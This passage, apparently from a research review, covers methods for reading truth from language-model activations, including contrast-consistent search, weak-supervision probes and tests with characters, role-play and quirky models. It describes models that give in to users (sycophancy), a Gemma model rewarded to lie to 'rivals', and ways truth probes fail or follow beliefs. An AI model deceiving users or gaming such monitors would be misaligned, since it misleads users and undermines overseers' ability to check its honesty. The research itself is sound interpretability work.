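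Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that has an exact solution and needs no random start. One version finds the direction that makes the average of XY as negative as possible, where X and Y are the positions of a pair's two activations along that direction. This keeps the consistency term of the variance formula above, −2E(XY), and drops the terms that reward variance alone. It matched CCS where CCS was stable and performed between CCS's best and worst runs elsewhere. It also fixed some failures of the principal-component method, raising accuracy on the city statements from 51% to 99% for activations read at the full stop.

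The calculation ranks directions by how strongly the two halves contrast along them. The first direction was clearly the strongest on datasets where CCS was stable, but several had similar strengths on datasets where CCS was unstable. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top direction's accuracy was close to chance, and the examples with the most extreme scores differed in whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant. The second direction reached 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run.

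A list like this can show, without any labels, that the contrast pairs differ in more than one way. It can't show which direction represents truth, and even a single strong direction could be the wrong feature. A modest number of weak labels could help choose among the first few directions. The supervisor's errors would then affect the result more than if the labels only decided which end of a direction means "true", but much less than if they were used to fit thousands of weights.

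Negation offers another check. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) fitted CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models and tested whether agreeing with a statement got about the same score as rejecting its opposite. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, which suggests that those probes had responded to the negation and not just to an extra word.

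### Other limits of working without labels

Canavan and colleagues found similar problems with features unrelated to a person's opinion. Their prompts asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. The probes' answers indicated whether a comment was toxic about as accurately as whether it was explicit, or more accurately. Changing the question in the prompt was not enough to change which feature the probes found.

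Label-free methods also work less well when one class is rare or absent in the training data. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, none of these methods had an AUROC above 0.75 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A researcher without labels may not know that a training set is this unbalanced.

The probes also gave confident scores to questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good probe should give the value judgements intermediate scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but their scores varied nearly as much on the political statements as on the maths. A high score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

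Methods that don't use probes depend on salience too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for a consistent set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. In one test, the researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. This preference was arbitrary and not salient to the model, and the method did no better than guessing.

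## When the most prominent direction is what someone believes

People's beliefs are harder to distinguish from truth than an added word like "Banana" is. A model that predicts human text benefits from representing what a person would call true, which matches the facts on most questions. Beliefs are also fairly consistent, since a person who accepts a statement usually rejects its negation. The loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which arbitrary features can satisfy, therefore does not stop a probe from learning what people believe instead of what is true.

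### The human-simulator argument

In their example of a diamond in a vault, Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training on human answers could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the prediction model has inferred, such as the diamond's position, into human terms. The "human simulator" uses only the footage and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers in simple scenarios. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

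If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the labels better than the other reporter. If they never do, both reporters fit equally well, and it is unclear which one training would find. Christiano and colleagues mostly analyse the case without mistakes, because the problem already arises there. The problem is worse with a weak supervisor, which makes many mistakes for the simulator to reproduce.

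A linear probe can't simulate anyone. It can copy a person's beliefs only if the model has already computed something close to them and encoded it linearly. But the belief direction doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with truth. Suppose a truth direction gives the right answer on a share *a* of questions, the supervisor is right on a share *q*, and their mistakes are independent. The truth direction then agrees with the labels on a share

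*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

For *a* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.8, this is 77%. A belief direction that predicts the supervisor's answers 78% of the time would fit the labels slightly better. If the supervisor were right 95% of the time, the belief direction would have to predict more than 90.5% of the answers to fit better. A real probe combines directions instead of choosing one, but the model's rough sense of what people tend to think could be enough to pull the probe away from the truth.

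### How many truth-like features a model has

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022), a companion essay to the CCS paper, first author Collin Burns guessed that the language models of the time might represent roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing closer to the truth. If so, even a probe trained on correct labels would find human opinion. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the "truth" that pretrained models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data.

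Burns expected much stronger models to also represent their own estimate of what is true. Suppose a prompt lists questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough text predictor that has this knowledge should continue the list correctly. Representing whether the text so far is true helps it do that, just as representing the mood of a review helps it predict the rest of the review. But Burns also thought a model might have the knowledge without ever computing whether a particular sentence is true, because its knowledge isn't connected to language in the right way.

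If a model has both features, a researcher has to tell them apart, which is easier if there are only a few candidates. Burns expected few, because a model has little reason to work out whether Bill Gates would believe a given statement unless the prompt mentions him. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They point out that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that models can represent a very large number of features.

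*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent specific kinds of human error. The study trained linear probes on six models to identify which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. On topics absent from their training data, the probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with about 9.5% for always naming the most common misconception. In every model, the misconception could be read from an earlier layer than the answer's correctness. The probes may have relied partly on the wording of the question or the option. Still, a probe would need a direction that identifies a misconception in order to copy a supervisor who holds it.

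This is also why Burns and colleagues at OpenAI warn that their weak-to-strong results may be too optimistic. Pretraining encourages strong models to learn how people go wrong much more than how small models do. They call this difference "imitation saliency" and suggest testing it by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models.

### A character's opinion in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free methods would find an opinion instead of the correct answer. They gave DeepMind's Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In the prompt, they introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they stated whether she thought it was positive or negative. They chose her opinion at random, so a probe that followed Alice perfectly would classify about half of the reviews correctly.

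CCS, the principal-component method and a clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. With the random words "Banana" and "Shed", CCS had failed from only some of its 50 random starting points, but with Alice's opinion the results no longer split into two groups. In a plot of the activations, the most visible division was between the two opinions, and positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups within each half. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout the experiments, so the correct answer was still linearly encoded.

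The prompt strongly pushed the model towards Alice's opinion. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times, in increasingly emphatic terms. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have detected repeated words rather than what Alice believed. Each half of a contrast pair ended by calling the review positive or negative, and the half that matched Alice's opinion also repeated her word, so either kind of probe would have given the same results.

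Their next experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion on the final question unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company. She got those wrong on purpose, and the prompt explained that she doesn't like capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "true", so they could see whether a probe was wrong specifically about companies.

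Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on companies but did well on other topics, which is hard to explain as ordinary inaccuracy. However, the principal-component and clustering methods remained accurate on companies, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. This experiment isolates belief better than the one with repeated words, but its effect was weaker and less reliable.

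### Maths solutions and political statements

Canavan and colleagues compared a character's opinion with more superficial distractions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths word problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and attached a distracting feature to one of the two at random. They measured how well different methods picked the correct solution.

| Feature attached to one solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
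|---|---|
| The prompt indicates that a character agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| It has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| It is in the past or future tense instead of the present | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement caused the largest drop because it was the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the size of that drop, so the drop can't also confirm the explanation. An independent measure of salience, such as how much the activations vary along each feature's direction, would strengthen the argument.

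The character was right only half the time, so agreeing with it brought no advantage. A probe trained on weak labels would be worse off if the supervisor shared the character's opinions, because training would then reward the probe for following those opinions.

Another test used public statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact instead of an invented character. The statements were labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as intended. When the prompt asked about correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except ensembles that combined many principal components.

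This is closer to a realistic failure, because political leaning is a property of the statements themselves, and a supervisor who tends to accept claims from one side would produce labels that correlate with it. However, political leaning is much easier for a model to judge than truth. The wording of a claim about taxes often reveals who would make it, but checking the claim may require details from a particular budget, which a model with 8 billion parameters may not know. The result may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as the prominence of politics.

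### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user rather than answer accurately. A probe that tracks truth should detect it, but Ying and colleagues' probes mostly could not. The researchers first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and maths questions without context, then asked again with a biography of an expert user, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics, who stated a preferred answer. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. They paired each sycophantic response with one to the same question and biography, but where the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

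Probes trained on ordinary statements barely distinguished the two, with the AUROC of about 0.55 reported earlier. Probes trained on sycophantic cases exceeded 0.95 on new ones, so the activations contained a clear difference. Ying and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents its sycophancy in a different direction from other falsehoods.

The model may also have changed its estimate, which would be reasonable because an expert's opinion is evidence. If it did, a good truth probe would score both the original answer and the new one as true, and we would expect an AUROC near 0.5. The labels compare the model's response with its earlier answer, so they don't by themselves distinguish a model that changed its estimate from one that only changed its output.

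Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, made sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on four types of ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic cases in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that, for ordinary true and false statements, truth directions were very similar before and after post-training and probes transferred between the two versions with little loss. Both results could hold if post-training left the direction for ordinary statements almost unchanged but moved sycophantic answers away from it.

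In the second failure, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

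A probe trained on the dishonest prompt and tested on ordinary facts had an AUROC of about 0.28. This is below chance because the training labels were the reverse of the literal truth, and flipping the probe's sign would give 0.72. A probe trained and tested on the dishonest prompt also scored above 0.95. Reversing the labels doesn't affect separability, so true and false statements must still have been almost perfectly separable under that prompt. The prompt changed the direction that separated them, and a probe trained only on ordinary statements missed the new direction.

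The same could happen to a probe trained on weak labels. A probe that tracks truth perfectly on the plain statements its supervisor labeled may still fail on conversations in which users express opinions.

### Playing a historical character

A model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such role-play changes what a truth probe reads from the activations. They used ten historical figures and five generic people from a particular period. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, any difference in the probe's output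 between the two groups reflects the character's beliefs and not the truth.

The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 statements from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, then rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. To test the model's behaviour, they had it assert a falsehood, challenged the claim, and checked whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they checked whether the model used the falsehood when answering a related question.

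A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers written in character produced an even more convincing worldview but hardly changed the truth scores. The table compares this with two deeper kinds of training. Character training teaches the model to follow a short description of the character's voice and worldview and then to describe itself as the character. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

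| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of falsehoods | Falsehoods defended | Falsehoods used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different falsehoods from the first two. Its truth-score figure covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them, and its other figures cover a wider range of claims.

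The character's beliefs did have a small effect on the truth scores. For all 15 characters, prompting lowered the scores of falsehoods the character believed less than it lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would reject, but the absolute scores of the two groups stayed close. The probe's scores were also somewhat related to behaviour. In the models fine-tuned on in-character answers, the share of claims the model defended rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

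Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject. The cosine between this probe's direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to transfer, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the result fits the small effect of role-play on the truth scores, and suggests that a model can encode what people of some era believed separately from what is true.

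A probe trained on weak labels can copy its supervisor's errors even when truth and belief have separate directions. In the earlier example, the truth and belief features were also at right angles, and the probe still became almost a copy of the supervisor when the belief feature was strong. With separate directions, a probe could in principle use one feature without the other, but it would need information other than the weak labels to determine which one to use.

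"True" in this study also means true according to present-day knowledge. The truth direction therefore differs from a direction for what people believed in Darwin's time, but it could still represent what well-informed people believe now rather than what is true. Burns's conjecture is compatible with either possibility.

Character training, one of the deeper kinds of training, changed the truth direction more than training on in-character answers did. The average cosine between the direction before and after training was 0.40 for character training and 0.82 for in-character answers. The character-trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Enough fine-tuning on weak labels that reflect a supervisor's false beliefs might similarly change the representation that a researcher later hopes to probe.

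### Misconceptions that many people share

Most of these experiments put the belief into the prompt or had the model play a role. An ordinary supervisor who labels questions about nutrition doesn't appear in the prompt. The probe could copy that supervisor's misconceptions only if the model represented them without being told about them, and did so prominently enough to compete with its representation of the truth.

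The best-known dataset for studying this is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model at the time truthfully answered 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, as Lin and colleagues say we should expect if models learn false answers by imitating text. These were models like GPT-3, so we can't infer much about current models from the scores, but the popular answers to the questions still differ from the correct ones.

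Farquhar and colleagues tried label-free methods on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and improved when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Presenting this as an instruction to a professor made little difference. Laurito and colleagues saw a similar improvement with the principal-component method, although a probe trained on correct labels did equally well with either prompt.

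One explanation is that popular belief is more prominent than truth by default and that the instruction reverses this. But the accuracy figures don't show whether the probes' mistakes were the popular misconceptions. The plain prompt may instead have made truth less prominent without making any particular belief more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues found that the differences between prompts were less systematic on other models.

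Models seem to encode the correct answers even where misconceptions are common. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained probes with correct labels on TruthfulQA, using the outputs of individual attention heads, which are components within a layer. A second probe, trained at right angles to the best direction, also did better than chance. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a direction learned from science questions also did better on TruthfulQA than the output of three small models. That direction could not have been fitted to the style of TruthfulQA's answers, so it is better evidence that models represent truth separately from popular belief, although the output baseline was weak.

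In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes trained on separate sets of true and false statements did not reliably track whether a model's own answers were correct, but they did help to predict whether the model would retract an answer. The researchers conclude that such probes may read what the model treats as true, which can be wrong. If so, the probes would be reading more than a prediction of what people say. But a model might also retract an answer because it predicts that a person would reject it.

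A more direct test would be to train a probe on labels that contain real misconceptions and score it only on the disagreement cases. The statements that Sturgeon and colleagues wrote would suit this well because they include modern facts that the characters would have denied. A researcher could label all the statements as Darwin would have and check whether the probe recovers the modern answers. Unlike a small language model, this supervisor would make mistakes that people really made and that are described in the strong model's training data.

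Even if a probe passed such a test, part of Burns's conjecture would remain open. The answer key for a misconception comes from experts, so a probe could pass by finding what an expert would say. Such a probe would still correct the mistakes of a supervisor who knows less than the experts, but it would fail on questions that the experts get wrong.

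## Checking that the probe follows truth and not the supervisor

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 easy questions, all correctly. The labels then match both the truth and the supervisor's beliefs, so a probe trained on them could follow either. Neither its fit to the labels nor its accuracy on similar questions can show which. To solve this identification problem, a researcher needs questions that the supervisor gets wrong, and someone who knows the right answers.

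### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a game to make the problem precise. The prompt tells a language model that an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that neither letter always stands for the same value.

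| Trial | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials the true value and the prescribed answer always agree, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe on these trials to detect the truth therefore gives the same weights as training it to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so

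AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu rewarded for lying to rivals until it did so on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the true values as labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly encoded. A researcher who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its low score that the model had stopped representing the truth.

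The second probe can't have got this result from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. If the true value, the prescribed answer and the role are each written as +1 or −1, the true value is the product of the other two, and no weighted sum of two such numbers reproduces their product. The activations must contain something closer to the true value itself.

Identical labels do not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value every time, regardless of the truth, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. Whether a probe reverses also depends on the layer. In the cases Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, probes that reversed at the final layer scored 1.000 at earlier layers.

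Jayabahu acknowledges two limits. The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first only about 350, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More seriously, the prompt stated the answer, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial could read a stated value by layer 4, but for the value the model had to work out, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied to rivals reliably in the harder version.

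With weak labels, the supervisor's answer takes the place of the prescribed answer. Questions the supervisor gets right are like ally trials, and disagreement cases are like rival trials. On disagreement cases, the truth is the supervisor's answer reversed, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.1 for the supervisor's answers. For the same reason, training only on disagreement cases would not help, and the probe needs both kinds of question.

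Ashuach and colleagues faced the same choice when they compared a model's own activations with another model's. They trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, because a test set made up mostly of agreements can hide a real difference between probes. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On the disagreements, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths.

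### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A probe can also track the model's own judgement instead of truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each of thousands of maths problems and film questions from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether each answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs for which the model gave the same verdict on both answers, with a probability of at least 70% each time.

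The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. Lu computed a difference-of-means direction between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. It followed which answers the model endorsed, even though it was computed from labels that recorded only correctness.

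Lu then estimated a direction for each property. Writing μ for the average activation of a group, the two directions are

correctness = ½[(μ_correct, endorsed − μ_wrong, endorsed) + (μ_correct, rejected − μ_wrong, rejected)]

judgement = ½[(μ_correct, endorsed − μ_correct, rejected) + (μ_wrong, endorsed − μ_wrong, rejected)]

On the conflicting cases in the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing. This can happen if the two directions overlap. Compared with an endorsed wrong answer, a rejected correct answer then scores higher for being correct but lower for being rejected, and the second effect can be larger.

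This result is less of a problem if the probe is meant to correct a supervisor. A probe can normally recover at most the model's best estimate, and Lu selected cases in which the model was confidently wrong. Such a probe is still useful if the model's estimates are more accurate than the supervisor's. But the model is likely to confirm the probe's remaining mistakes, so asking it to verify the probe's answers is a poor check.

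### Models trained to make mistakes

The Alice and Bob experiments test many more kinds of error than the ally and rival game does. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. Bob's mistakes follow a different rule in each dataset. In one, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital, and in another, he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

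The probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the AUROC gap between two other probes, both on the final layer, that a probe closes. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

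| Method | PGR when fitted to Alice's easy questions | PGR when fitted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | not tested |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | not tested |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 0.54 | 0.15 |

Both columns give results on Bob's hardest questions. Methods without labels are attractive mainly because they can use questions nobody can answer, including the hard ones of interest. Here, adding those questions made these methods much worse, even though the researchers used correct answers to choose which end of each direction meant "true". However, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its score on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to its score on Bob's hard ones. For probes trained with labels, a good score on the training distribution was a less reliable guide.

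The unreliable cases came mostly from later layers, where some probes followed what the model was about to output. Probes on middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer that satisfies

AUROC at this layer − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC at the best layer − 0.5)

They measure both AUROCs on held-out questions of the kind used for training. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. If layers 12, 16 and 20 score 0.85, 0.89 and 0.90, the rule selects layer 16. If no layer qualifies, the rule selects the middle layer.

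The rule reduces the risk that the probe copies the model's output, but not necessarily the risk that it copies a supervisor's beliefs. As described earlier, probes could read a student's misconception from an earlier layer than they could read whether the answer was correct. A probe on an early layer can also reverse true and false on negated statements, so the questions used to choose the layer should include negations.

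The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers added the errors by fine-tuning. They changed the models as little as they could. Even so, they acknowledge that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural circuitry, and that the new knowledge didn't have to compete with much else for space. Fine-tuning also taught each model to give Alice's correct answers on the same narrow task, which may have made truth unusually prominent. A model could represent a misconception learned from millions of documents quite differently.

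The probes' training labels were also all correct, so the experiments test whether a probe that learned truth in one setting still follows it in another, not whether a probe can learn the truth despite wrong labels.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found another weakness in the design. They studied detectors that flag unusual activations, which Mallen and colleagues had also tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Since every untruthful prompt contained the name Bob, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without the name Alice. When each character had 16 names, detection improved on only one dataset and stayed the same or got worse on the rest. Two of the models also failed to learn Bob's mistakes on some datasets. These results weaken the case for the detectors more than for the truth probes, whose training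 prompts all contained the same name.

### Training on easy questions

Correct labels are often available only for easy questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* measures how much is lost by training on those instead of hard ones:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The comparison uses scores on hard questions from a model trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions and one prompted without examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, hard training gives 60% and easy training gives 58%, easy training recovers 80% of the gap between no training and hard training. Across four datasets of science, maths and general-knowledge questions, easy training usually recovered between 70% and 100% of this gap, and linear probes were among the methods tested. The share recovered may begin to fall when the training questions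 are much easier than the test questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

One study sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. At distant levels, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original.

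The two studies define "easy" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models had little relation to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many that models find hard, so training on it covers more of the range of difficulty for models. Human difficulty determines which questions a supervisor can label, so the more optimistic study is closer to the situation of interest. Kordi and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning, and a probe has less freedom than a fine-tuned model to adapt to one level of difficulty.

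Canavan and colleagues also tested whether their probe trained on number comparisons could handle a much less similar task, distinguishing safe sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that download and run malware. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. A CCS probe fitted to a balanced set of command sequences reached 0.75 on the smaller model, so its activations contained a better direction that training on the easy labels had not found. The larger model may represent truth in a more general way, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

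### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

The probe trained on number comparisons had a clear advantage in the malware test because it wasn't trained on the command sequences, so it didn't matter how many of them were malicious. The label-free methods did worse when malicious sequences were rare or absent, and they did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute the poor results on balanced data partly to prominent features such as the length of the answer. A researcher who checks a probe only on a balanced benchmark of maths problems would miss the effects of both imbalance and prominent features.

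The test with political value judgements also came with a way to measure overconfidence. With G for the scores on maths solutions and P for those on political claims, Canavan and colleagues defined

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

The result is 1, the ideal value, if half of the maths scores are +1, the other half are −1 and all the political scores are 0. It is 0.5 if the political scores are also split between +1 and −1, and it approaches 0 if the method only separates maths from politics. No label-free method and no method trained on easy questions reached 0.6.

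CCS failed by mostly separating the two subjects, and a prompting method that repeatedly reused its own answers as examples failed by classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. A supervised probe did well when the researchers gave the political claims a training target of 0.5. This requires someone to recognise which questions have no answer, which is often easier than answering hard ones. Adding a few dozen such questions to a test set is therefore an easy way to check whether a probe's confidence is informative.

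### Ensembles and combinations

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making probes more robust. The first was to train one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target questions and an ordinary loss on labelled easy questions. The CCS loss should steer the probe towards features prominent in the target questions, and the labels should rule out features unrelated to truth.

The second was an ensemble, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. One version set the weights by consensus. It added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on most examples. The other used the easy questions to set the weights. If component *i* has an AUROC of *a_i* on them, its weight is proportional to

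e^((*a_i* − 0.5)/0.1)

A component with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

These methods helped only sometimes. Only ensembles of principal components did not follow political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, and they still had a similar problem with news comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges: prominent rival features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions.

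Consensus offers limited protection because, if most of the components partly track what people believe, adding them up strengthens that shared signal. Voting removes errors that differ between probes, but not a misconception they share. The easy labels don't remove it either if it never comes up in the easy questions.

### A checking procedure

The most direct check is to collect trusted answers to questions that the supervisor gets wrong, keep them out of training, and report the probe's accuracy on them separately. A probe that copies the supervisor scores 0% on these questions, and one that is right only by chance scores 50%. Overall accuracy is much less informative. In the earlier two-feature example, a probe that had become almost a copy of its supervisor scored 80% overall but only 5% on the questions its supervisor got wrong.

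If the supervisor is right on a share *q* of questions, finding *n* disagreement cases takes about *n*/(1 − *q*) questions with trusted answers. For 25 cases, that is 125 questions if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. Jayabahu uses the same calculation with a minimum of 25 cases and warns that this minimum doesn't guarantee a precise result. If a probe gets 19 of 25 disagreement cases right, its accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

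The next step is to score the same probe, with its weights frozen, in every condition, such as easy and hard questions, or prompts with and without the supervisor's opinion. Training a new probe for each condition makes it hard to tell whether the model's activations changed or only the probe did. Jayabahu demonstrated this with 14 versions of a prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals. When a new probe was trained on each version's ally trials and tested for the truth on its rival trials, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same rival trials. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

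It is safer to report results for both a frozen probe and a new probe trained on the target task. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on stated values to the task with two queues, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on that task reached 1.000. If only the frozen probe fails, the activations still encode the truth, but along a different direction.

The third check requires no trusted answers in advance. A researcher runs the probe on new questions, finds the ones where its answer differs from the supervisor's, and has experts judge a random sample of them. The experts shouldn't know which answer came from the probe.

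Suppose the probe differs from the supervisor on 120 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and experts side with the probe on 42 of 60 sampled disagreements, or 70%. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right whenever they differ. The probe has therefore corrected about 84 of the supervisor's mistakes and introduced about 36 new ones. The estimated gain in accuracy is

12% × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 4.8 percentage points

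The standard error of the 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3/60), or about 6 percentage points. The experts' true rate of agreement with the probe could plausibly be from 58% to 82%, which puts the gain between roughly 2 and 8 points. The probe very likely improves on the supervisor. Judging all 120 disagreements would remove the sampling error for these 1,000 questions, but the gain on new questions would still be uncertain.

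This calculation doesn't require the supervisor's accuracy, since the 880 questions on which the two agree can't affect the difference between their accuracies. But the two may share many mistakes on those questions. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 mistakes, and the probe repeats 116 of them. Experts should therefore judge some of the agreements too, especially in subjects where the supervisor's labels may reflect a misconception. Breaking the results down by subject would also be useful, because an average gain of 4.8 points could hide a loss in one subject.

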